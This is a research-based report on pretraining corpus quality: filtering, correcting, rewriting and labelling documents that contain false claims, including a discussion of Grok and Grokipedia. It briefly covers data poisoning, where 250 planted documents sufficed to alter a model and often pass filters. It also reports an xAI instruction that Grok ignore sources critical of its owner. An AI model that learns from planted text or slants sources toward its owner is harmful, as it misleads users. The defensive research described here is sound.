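A rule that discards any document with an error would remove 74% of documents with 40 claims and nearly all of those with 100, leaving a corpus of mostly short pages. In a thousand documents of 40 claims each, it would remove all 1,320 false claims along with about 28,000 true ones, or 21 for every false one. These figures assume a perfect checker. With a checker that flagged 7.5% of all claims, including false alarms, the rule would discard 96% of these 40-claim documents.

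A more lenient rule would discard less data but do little to reduce errors. Removing only documents with three or more false claims would discard 14% of all documents and lower the error rate from 3.3% to 2.4%.

If a few worthless pages contained all the false claims, removing those pages would be an ideal fix. Meng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the false claims in about 4.5 million documents from ClimbMix, a web corpus that NVIDIA had already curated. It found an average of 0.35 per document, and none in 72% of documents. If the same number of errors had been scattered at random, about 70% of documents would have had none (*e*^−0.35), so these errors were hardly clustered. The true number of errors is probably higher, since the model listed only those it was confident about. Removing every document with a marked error would still discard 28% of the documents.

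### Filtering parts of a document

A filter can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by removing medical text from a corpus, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They tried two ways of removing a token. In the first, called loss masking, the token stays in the text as context for later words, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model can't use it as context.

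In the invented Halvern pamphlet, loss masking would stop the model from learning to write "1887" after "ended in March" but keep the rest of the passage. The wrong year could still be in the model's input when it learned to predict the words that follow. Replacing the year with a placeholder would prevent both.

In the medical experiment, token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text after training with tokens hidden only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

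This is good evidence for using a smaller unit, but false claims are harder to pick out than medical ones. Rathi and Radford's classifier had an F1 of 0.89, partly because medical passages contain recognisable words. A false claim may differ from a true one only in a date, such as "1887" instead of "1878". Rathi and Radford also found that small increases in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A more aggressive threshold partly compensated for poor labels in larger models, but it also removed more useful text.

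### Sources that are mostly false

Filtering suits a source that is wrong most of the time. If 60% of a site's claims are false, removing the site discards two true claims for every three false ones. It also eliminates coherent errors, which often recur across a site's pages.

An editor can judge a site by checking a random sample of its claims. If 30 of 50 sampled claims are false, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false claims across the whole site is roughly 46% to 74%. At the 6.5 minutes per claim that Semnani and colleagues' annotators needed, the check would take less than six hours, however many pages the site has. If the editor removes the site, articles elsewhere that describe and refute its claims can stay in the corpus, so the model can still learn what the claims are and why they are wrong.

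Spam is even easier to filter, because it has almost no true content to lose. Planted material isn't worth keeping either, but filters have to catch nearly all of it, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to change a model's behaviour. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a filter catches 70%, 300 remain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that a substantial share of planted text gets through standard filters. Developers therefore need checks designed for planted text as well as a general quality filter.

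### Choosing documents by their errors

A developer can treat the number of errors in a document as one of several factors in deciding whether to select it, rather than ignoring errors or discarding every document that contains them. Meng and colleagues tested this with AutoData, a system in which a language model writes a program for selecting documents. The system trains small models on the selected documents, which takes about ten minutes, and the language model uses the results to improve the program.

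The main measure was bits per byte, the average number of binary digits a model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. For the annotated part of ClimbMix, the program could use Gemini 3 Flash's counts of false factual claims, reasoning steps, and invalid reasoning steps. Gemini had to quote each error and explain why it was wrong. The researchers compared these counts with information about each document that took less computation to obtain.

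| Information the program could use | Best result, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.95181 |
| Length and variety of wording | 0.95043 |
| Topic and format | 0.95041 |
| Perplexity | 0.95037 |
| Counts of errors and reasoning steps | 0.95021 |
| All of the above | 0.95048 |

The counts did best, and Meng and colleagues conclude that they add information missing from statistics that take little compute. The evidence for this is weak. The counts beat perplexity by 0.00016, while the reported variation for random selection is 0.00077. The program with all the information did worse than the one with only the counts, even though it could have used the counts alone, which suggests that luck in the search mattered more than the choice of information.

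Even a clear lead wouldn't show that counting factual errors helps, because the program had all three counts and the lead could have come from choosing pages with more reasoning. The test text also came from ClimbMix and had the same kinds of errors, so predicting it better doesn't mean a model is more accurate. A fairer experiment would change only the count of factual errors and then ask the models factual questions.

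The paper's result on quality filters is clearer. A standard classifier that favours forum explanations and chatbot answers did worse than random selection at all five model sizes tested. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.750 bits per byte with the classifier and 0.706 with random selection (lower is better). The classifier's average on 22 other tasks was also worse at four of the five sizes, mostly by small margins. Part of the gap in bits per byte arises because the test favours random selection, which resembles the test text more closely than any filtered selection does. NVIDIA had also already removed most of the junk from ClimbMix, the source dataset, so a second quality filter could do little except narrow the range of text.

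### Who and what filters remove

Filters can remove some groups of people from a corpus more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. For each of the five filters for harmful language, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women.

The difference was largest for the Shutterstock lexicon, which removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. It also removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men of "post-colonial" origin, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The other four harm filters each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. Pornography explains part of the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the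 filters removed.

The two quality filters removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing harmful language. One, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The other removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen the inputs and outputs of a model in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, it compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. The Shutterstock lexicon flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%. All three guardrails showed the same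 pattern, but a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Because the comparison included only flagged sentences, these percentages are much higher than the share of all such mentions that a filter would remove.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. In one example, a classifier had flagged a harmless description of how doctors examine warts. The students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but both usually chose to keep the text, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

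κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.46 indicates only moderate agreement. It implies that about 72% agreement would be expected by chance, compared with the 85% observed. The sample also deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general. It is still high enough that, before using a filter on a whole corpus, a developer should have people read a sample of what it removes and compare the losses between groups.

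### When the aim is for a model not to know

Some of the best evidence for filtering comes from attempts to keep certain knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about areas of biology that someone could misuse to cause serious harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger version of their filter used only a word list and removed about 8% of pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a weaker version used a classifier to put back harmless documents that the word list had removed. The control was a matched model trained on the unfiltered text.

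The researchers tested the filtered models on a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

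The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did.

The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web needs other safeguards too. The experiment also covered only one model size and one subject, and multiple-choice questions are a limited measure of what a model can do.

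The researchers also had a language model write false versions of a separate collection of documents on the same areas of biology, and added these to the training text. They expected this to make the models more resistant, but it gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores on the test. One explanation they suggest is that the language model changed each document separately, so the false claims weren't consistent across documents. This would fit the evidence that models learn coherent errors more easily than random ones.

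O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers have found that training only on the safest text can make a model comply with harmful requests more often.

Filtering is harder to use against ordinary factual errors than against dangerous knowledge. A word list can find documents about a subject, but not the ones that are wrong about it. The developer also wants the model to give the right answer, so filtering is enough only if the remaining documents contain it.

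## Correcting and rewriting documents

Correction suits documents with one or two errors among many true claims, the kind that filtering handles worst. It keeps the true claims and puts the right answer into the corpus, which filtering can't do. But someone has to know the right answer, and every change to a text can introduce a new mistake.

### The smallest edit

A small edit is easier to review than a full rewrite. To check the change from "1887" to "1878" in the invented Halvern pamphlet, a reviewer only has to look at one number, but to check a rewrite they would have to compare every claim with the original.

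Sometimes two equally small edits would each correct an error, and the editor has to read the surrounding text to choose between them. For example, "Paris is the capital of Germany" becomes true if the editor changes "Germany" to "France" or "Paris" to "Berlin". In an article about Germany, "Berlin" is the right change.

One edit can also require another. Suppose the pamphlet included a line that the strike ended eleven years after the mill opened in 1876. That fits 1887, but once the year is corrected to 1878, "eleven" has to become "two". A program that corrects each claim separately could miss this and leave the pamphlet inconsistent.

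### Factual error correction

Researchers call the automatic version of this work factual error correction. A program locates the wrong words, retrieves evidence, edits the words to match it, and checks the result. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as revising a false claim with minimal editing to make it faithful to the evidence.

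Training a program to correct false claims is difficult because few datasets pair such claims with their corrections. Earlier systems used one model, the masker, to hide the words it identified as wrong, and a second model to fill the gap from the evidence. If the year in "March 1887" was wrong but the masker hid "March", the error stayed in the text.

To remove the masker, He and colleagues trained a model to put errors into true claims, ran it on many true claims, and discarded the poor results. They then trained a corrector on the remaining pairs of false and true claims. On a public dataset, the corrector beat the best earlier method of its kind by 10.59 points, or 19.3%, on SARI, which scores the words a system adds, deletes and keeps. It also beat an early version of ChatGPT, which had some worked examples in its prompt, by 7.16 points, but that comparison is now mainly of historical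 interest.

Current systems use general-purpose models and web searches. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) corrects answers written by language models. A model splits an answer into claims, replaces pronouns with names, and searches Google for each claim. It then checks whether each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another.

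The program combines these judgements into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5, while a passage from a reliable source starts near 0.99. A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true, one that ends below 0.5 counts as false, and one that stays at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified. The model then receives the answer, the false claims with the relevant evidence, and the unverified claims. It writes a new answer that corrects the false claims and omits the unverified ones. The program scores the new answer the same way and keeps it only if a larger share of its claims has support. It can repeat the process until the share reaches a target or stops rising.

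On 200 explanations from a dataset built on a Reddit forum, the share of supported claims rose from 62–78% to 84–97%, depending on the model. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the same program guided the corrections and scored the results, and because omitting unverified claims raises the score without correcting anything. For example, if six of ten claims have support and the model drops two unverified ones, the score rises from 60% to 75%.

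A human check of 30 answers is more informative. The answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. The reviewers judged that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the false claims, but also that it had omitted or misstated 27.7% of the true ones. The figure doesn't separate omissions from misstatements.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested correctors on 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting evidence. An ideal corrector would leave them all unchanged. According to another model acting as judge, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13% to 40% of them, depending on the model it used. Models that corrected the claims from memory changed at least 70%, although some of those changes may only have added detail. Correctors should do less damage to ordinary text, since most true claims don't come with evidence against them.

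The benefit also depends on how many errors there are to fix. FactCorrector made almost no difference on answers about history, where typically more than 89% of claims already had support. Four rival methods, each run with four models, lowered the share of supported claims in 12 of the 16 combinations.

### From answers to a corpus

FactCorrector would need several changes to work on a corpus. When it corrects an answer, the model can use the question to work out what the text is for, but a web page has no question attached. The program would have to recognise novels, quotations and refutations, so that it didn't "correct" a witness's lie in a court report. It would also need the page's date, to avoid replacing the 2012 count of exoplanets with the current one.

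The corrector should also leave unverified claims alone. Omitting them is sensible in an answer that a user may act on, but in a corpus it would remove true facts about obscure subjects. The corrector should edit only the wrong words instead of rewriting the whole text, so that the other claims can't change.

Another obstacle is the number of model calls, which grows with the number of claims multiplied by the number of passages. A page with 40 claims and three different passages for each would have 120 passages, and comparing every claim with every passage would take 4,800 comparisons, before counting any other calls. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a model with five billion parameters to write a correction in a single call. On the Reddit explanations, it raised the share of supported claims by between 8% and 25%, while the full system raised it by between 27% and 36%. These percentages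 are each change divided by the average of the scores before and after. A developer could use the small model on most pages and save the full system for claims that could do serious harm.

### Rewriting to get more text

Developers already rewrite documents on a large scale, but usually to get more good text. Quality filters sometimes discard 99% of a web crawl, and computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes REWIRE, a method meant to make the discarded pages usable. It starts with web pages that have passed simple rules and duplicate removal but not a quality classifier.

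The team gives each page to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in a prompt that presents the page as a draft by an AI assistant. The model is instructed to identify the draft's purpose, plan the task as an expert would, and write a version that is better organised, more deeply reasoned and no shorter. The instructions don't include checking facts. A small classifier then scores the new versions, favouring those that resemble chatbot answers and forum explanations, and the team keeps the top 10%.

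The researchers mixed these rewrites with the best 10% of the original pages. For models with seven billion parameters, they compared this mixture with original pages alone:

| Training text | MMLU accuracy | Average on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 32.6% | 42.0 |
| Best original pages and best rewrites | 44.7% | 44.5 |
| Best original pages from a pool twice as large | 35.6% | 42.5 |

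On the 22-task average, random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. The gain was 1.0 point for models with one billion parameters and 1.3 points for models with three billion. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded. Three-billion-parameter models trained only on rewrites averaged 31.7, compared with 36.2 for those trained on the best original pages, which is a good reason to add rewrites without deleting the originals.

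Generating 100 billion tokens took about 88,000 hours on H100 chips. At that rate, producing a rewritten corpus the size of Olmo 3's would take about 5.3 million hours.

Other projects stay closer to the source. WRAP (2024) has a model paraphrase web pages in a set style, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format, and trains on both the originals and the paraphrases. Nguyen and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC rewrites weaker pages in Wikipedia's style and turns better ones into questions and answers or condensed summaries, which should only restate what the page already contains. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, also rephrased some of their training text so that the model would train on the same facts in different wording.

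### Whether the new text keeps the old meaning

Nguyen and colleagues compared 1,000 documents with their REWIRE rewrites by converting both to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring the similarity between them. The rewrites were much closer to their originals than random pages were, but less close than Wikipedia-style paraphrases. When similarity was low, the original was often short or jumbled, and the model had made up much of the new text.

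In one case the original page was spam, nonsense sentences mixed with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tidy guide with three methods and numbered steps. Because the page contained no instructions, every step came from the model's memory. The guide may be mostly right, but no one can check it against the original page.

High similarity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One of the paper's examples of a close rewrite is a page on surgery without blood transfusions. The new version adds that this approach lowers the risk of complications from transfusions, a plausible medical claim that isn't in the original. Small factual changes also barely alter embeddings. The Halvern passage would have nearly the same embedding with "1878" as with "1887", whichever date was in the original.

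The Kimi K2 team's technical report describes a similar safeguard, which compares the meaning of each rephrased passage with its source before training. This check can catch errors that rephrasing introduces, but not those already in the source, because a faithful paraphrase repeats them. Rephrasing a false page ten times would add ten documents with the same error, making it harder for accurate documents to outweigh.

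These projects mostly don't measure whether rewriting corrects facts. REWIRE tests this only indirectly, through the trained models' scores. Adding rewrites raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 23.4% to 26.6% on the version of TruthfulQA with one right answer per question, which asks about common misconceptions, and from 51.3% to 54.3% on a set of general-knowledge tests. These gains are encouraging, but the rewrites also gave the model more varied text, a chatbot's style and some of the larger Llama model's knowledge, any of which could explain them. A direct test would count the false claims in a sample of pages before and after rewriting.

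### The break-even condition

Whether rewriting makes a corpus more accurate depends on how many errors it removes and how many it adds. Let *p* be the share of claims that are false. Suppose the rewriting model finds a share *d* of these and correctly fixes a share *c* of the ones it finds. It also damages a share *h* of the true claims, making them false. The new share of false claims is

*p*′ = *p* − *p* × *d* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

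Rewriting therefore helps only if *p* × *d* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which puts a limit on the damage:

*h* < (*p* × *d* × *c*)/(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 3.3%, Semnani and colleagues' figure for Wikipedia, and we assume that *d* is 60% and *c* is 90%, then *h* must stay below about 1.8% for the error rate to fall. In a million claims, the model would remove 17,820 errors. If it damaged 1% of the true claims, it would add 9,670 errors, and the error rate would fall to 2.5%. If it damaged 3%, it would add 29,010, and the error rate would rise to 4.4%.

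The limit is much stricter for accurate text:

| Claims that are false at the start | Most true claims the model can damage |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 23% |

In the human check, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of all the false claims, which corresponds to *d* × *c*. About 34% of the claims in those answers were false, so the corrections would have been worthwhile even if every true claim that didn't survive had become false. If only 3.3% of claims were false, the limit on *h* would be 2.3%. FactCorrector would meet that limit only if no more than about one in twelve of the true claims that didn't survive had become false and the rest had dropped out. Even then, the corpus would lose a quarter of its true claims.

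Small edits make the limit easier to meet than a full rewrite does, because they can damage only the claims that a checker flags, while a rewrite can damage any claim. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and one in five of the resulting edits makes a claim false, *h* is 1%.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. A developer who cares most about dangerous medical claims could accept a few wrong dates in exchange for correcting those claims. But the limit should arguably be lower if the model repeats its mistakes. A model that confuses the two Jonathan Brownings may do so on every page it rewrites, whereas a thousand human writers make different mistakes. Such consistent errors are more damaging than the same number of random ones, and harder to find because the rewritten pages would all agree. If each new error did twice as much harm as each old one, the limit of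 1.8% would fall to 0.9%.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a much larger project, as The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. He planned to use the next version of Grok, xAI's language model, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reasons were that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The complaint about errors is reasonable, since even Wikipedia probably has tens of millions of claims that conflict with others.

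One objection is that the plan is circular. Grok learned from the text it would be correcting, so it has probably absorbed any false story that the text repeats consistently. It might leave the story in place, or even add it to pages that were correct, and retraining would then reinforce it. The best reply is that a model doesn't have to work from memory, as when ChatGPT used web searches to find the errors in Bayer's test of Wikipedia articles. This answers the objection where independent evidence exists, but a rewrite of everything would include a great many claims that have none.

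Another objection is that one owner would settle disputed questions for everyone who uses the model. Musk asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the retraining, which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The Decoder argues that Grok was drifting towards its owner's opinions, and notes that an xAI employee had earlier told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the instruction was unauthorised and reversed it.

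Fact-checking might not reveal such a slant. In an *LLMPEDIA* experiment, models wrote encyclopedia articles with instructions to be neutral, left-leaning or conservative. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used more words such as "plunder", while the conservative ones contained more about development. Yet the share of checkable claims that were true differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two viewpoints.

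The best reply to this objection is that every corpus reflects someone's choices, including those of Wikipedia's editors and filter designers, and that no single rewrite would reach everyone because several companies train models. Both points are true, but rewriting replaces people's words instead of only selecting from them, as a filter does. The case for rewriting would be stronger if the company published every change and left disputed claims alone.

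Rewriting could also erase the historical record. Without the praise for Crake, the Halvern pamphlet would no longer show how a mill's owners defended a lockout. Supporters can answer that the originals would survive in libraries and on the web. Historians could still consult them, but a model trained only on the new version couldn't explain what people once believed. Training on both versions would largely solve this problem, although the old errors would remain in the corpus.

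It is unclear whether xAI has carried out the plan. Two later reports describe new data sources for Grok, which now belongs to SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, but they don't show whether xAI rewrote its existing corpus. Musk said in July 2026 that SpaceX's engineering data would supplement the training of the next model, according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports talks about buying customer records from defunct startups.

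### Grokipedia as a test

The nearest public test is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and that Grok largely wrote. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, quotes Musk as saying that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". This closely resembles the plan for the whole corpus, but it tests only the rewriting, not the effect of training on the rewritten articles.

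Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of the 885,279 articles available at launch and compared them with Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did this research independently.) Of these articles, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. They were nearly identical to the originals by an embedding measure, with an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the other articles. Some passages were exact copies, and the rewrite left in an obvious slip, "Commissioned on 1996", about an Indian power station.

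*LLMPEDIA* checked up to ten claims from each of 1,000 Grokipedia articles against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims and contradicted 1.8%, and the other 19.1% couldn't be settled. This comparison would count a successful correction of a Wikipedia error as false, but a check against selected other websites found a similar share contradicted, 1.7%. The researchers were comparing Grokipedia with their own system, which did better. They didn't check Wikipedia's articles by the same method, so their results don't show whether Grok made the articles more or less accurate.

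Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. Grokipedia's version had 5,600 words and 32 errors, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. A separate Grokipedia entry merged Adair with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002.

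This is only one subject, but it illustrates the break-even condition. A rewrite can't remove errors from an article that has none, so any mistake it introduces makes the article less accurate. Wikipedia's popular articles are a hard test for this reason, and rewriting might do better on web pages with many errors. Adair also thinks Grokipedia adds useful details and context, and that Wikipedia's article lacked any criticism of Adair's work. A model could suggest such additions for an editor to check.

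The rewriting also changed the sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Among articles without the Wikipedia notice, the figures were 11.7% and 0.9%. Using Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, but Grokipedia also did worse on ratings from outside experts. Sites rated very unreliable made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's.

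Studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) instead measured academic works as a share of all citations. In a comparison of 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026, Grokipedia had the lower share in 88% of pairs, and in a larger set of heavily edited articles it had the lower share in 69%. The share of all citations is the better measure, because a list of top sites leaves out most of the sources. Grokipedia also cited fewer sources per thousand words in both sets, so more of its text may lack a source readers can check.

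*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) is relevant to the worry about a single owner. It compares 1,614 biographies of politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's. Among the 1,022 politicians with congressional voting records, those who were more conservative had biographies that seemed to have more conservative authors, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

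Grokipedia made biographies of the most liberal politicians read as more liberal and those of the most conservative as more conservative. Biographies of Republicans whose races received money from Musk's political action committee showed no additional slant, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the owner's favourites would benefit. But the overall shift shows that one model can change hundreds of articles according to a single pattern, which a reader of any one biography would be unlikely to notice.

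Keeping a rewritten collection up to date is another problem. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had stopped accepting updates in April. Researchers writing for Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, had submitted the uncontroversial fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had suggested the same change, and some of their requests had been waiting since the day after the sale. Updates resumed in late September, but until then an article that was correct in April could become wrong because it did not reflect later events.

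## Labelling text by source, date and reliability

An editor who can't correct a doubtful document, or doesn't want to lose the rest of its content, can keep the text and put a label in front giving its source, date or estimated reliability. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to a page with the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore". A human reader takes the source into account, but standard pretraining treats all these pages the same way.

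### How a label changes training

Standard pretraining lowers the loss on a text *x* with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

loss(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

With a label *z* in front, the model predicts the same tokens but can also use the label:

loss(*x* | *z*) = −Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *z*, *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

The training loss covers only the text, so the model isn't trained to predict the label. Some developers include the label in the loss, but Gao and colleagues found in early tests that this slightly hurt results.

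Suppose 100 pages give the year a bridge opened, which was 1931. Of 40 pages labelled "Reliability: high", 38 have the right year and 2 have 1913. Of 60 labelled "Reliability: low", 24 have the right year and 36 have 1913. A model that matches these frequencies would give the following probabilities:

| Label before the question | 1931 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained without labels) | 62% | 38% |
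| "Reliability: high" | 95% | 5% |
| "Reliability: low" | 40% | 60% |

After training, a developer can put "Reliability: high" before every question, and the model will continue the text as a reliable page would. Filtering out the 60 doubtful pages would also produce 95%, so labelling has no advantage for this question, but it lets the model learn from everything else on those pages.

But if the invented company pamphlet is the only page about the Halvern strike, the model has no reliable page from which to learn the correct year. It may well repeat the wrong year, 1887, even when asked for reliable text.

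### Conditional training

Researchers call this method conditional training. Earlier models had used labels to control style or subject. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the method as a way to keep unwanted text in a pretraining corpus without having the model imitate it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A program scored each sentence, or each line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

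In the main experiment, the same classifier for offensive language produced the labels and scored the model's writing. The average probability it gave that a sample was offensive fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with labels. Some of this drop could reflect offensive writing that the classifier missed.

The researchers also compared labelling with filtering on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data, and following a style guide for Python code. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output on every task. But on personal data and code, the models trained with filtering differed most in their predictions from a much more capable model, a gap the researchers used as a rough measure of lost ability. Labelling offered a better balance between reducing unwanted output and preserving ability, although filtering reduced style violations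 more.

Introducing the labels early also helped. On personal data, models that had labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for models that had them only in the second half (lower is better).

Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the content they want models to avoid, but none of their three tasks measured whether the models' output was true. False claims are also harder to label than offensive language.

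### Naming the source

A source label can also affect how much a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits about the people each model had stored. Each useful biography appeared 100 times in the training text. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the tokens came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

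The junk reduced how much useful information the models stored by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two. With 300 repetitions instead of 100, the labelled models stored as much as models trained on 100 repetitions without junk, while unlabelled ones still stored only a third as much. The training data didn't explain that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph.

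This experiment measured how much knowledge the model stored, not whether that knowledge was true. The junk was no less true than the useful text, but each of its facts appeared less often. When the junk consisted of a few biographies repeated very often, it did no harm. By the same logic, labelling a conspiracy site that keeps repeating the same claims could help a model learn them.

Gao and colleagues tested source labels on real web pages by putting each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests with labels and 55.7% without them. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Labels also helped at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

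Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average, so the benefit came from marking which pages belonged together. But meaningful names were useful for steering the finished model. On a test of common sense, it answered 54.7% of questions correctly without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site before each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Part of the gain may come from format, since a trivia site contains questions with short answers.

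Most of the ten tests measure general knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring truth, and the labels raised the model's score on it from 35.2% to 38.5%. The model trained on 240 billion tokens without labels scored 37.8%, so most of this gain may reflect better learning in general. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a model can learn to rely more on one source than another. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random alias. Separate definitions linked aliases to names. For example, a definition might state that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen".

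Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. For example, an alias defined as Socrates might come with answers about someone from another country and century.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two labels, but without any questions about the new aliases. When they asked about those aliases, the model used the definitions from the reliable source more often. It had learned which label marked reliable definitions, and this changed what it learned from later text. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters.

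Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to measuring belief in true statements, but it measured agreement with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look reliable. A coherent error can also look reliable, because the pages that repeat it agree with one another.

The result may also depend on the artificial setup. On one test, the model learned definitions with a new label better than those with the reliable label, which the researchers can't explain. The effect weakened when each training step used more examples, as steps in pretraining do.

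Ordinary signs of credibility seem to matter less. *Believe It or Not* describes an experiment that rewrote false documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones, or none. The change hardly affected how strongly the model came to believe the false claim. Unlike the random strings, these names had no record of being right or wrong in the training data, and no other documents contradicted the false claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models do favour reputable sources when conflicting texts appear together in a prompt. An editor therefore can't assume that a respected name will have the same effect in a training document as in a prompt.

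### Labels in larger models

Source labels have since been used to train a large released model, Step 3.5 Flash, which uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a line before each training text that gives its type (such as book, paper or web page), language, subject and source. The model at first learned to predict this line as well as the text, and later only the text. The stated aim was faster learning, and the listed fields don't include reliability.

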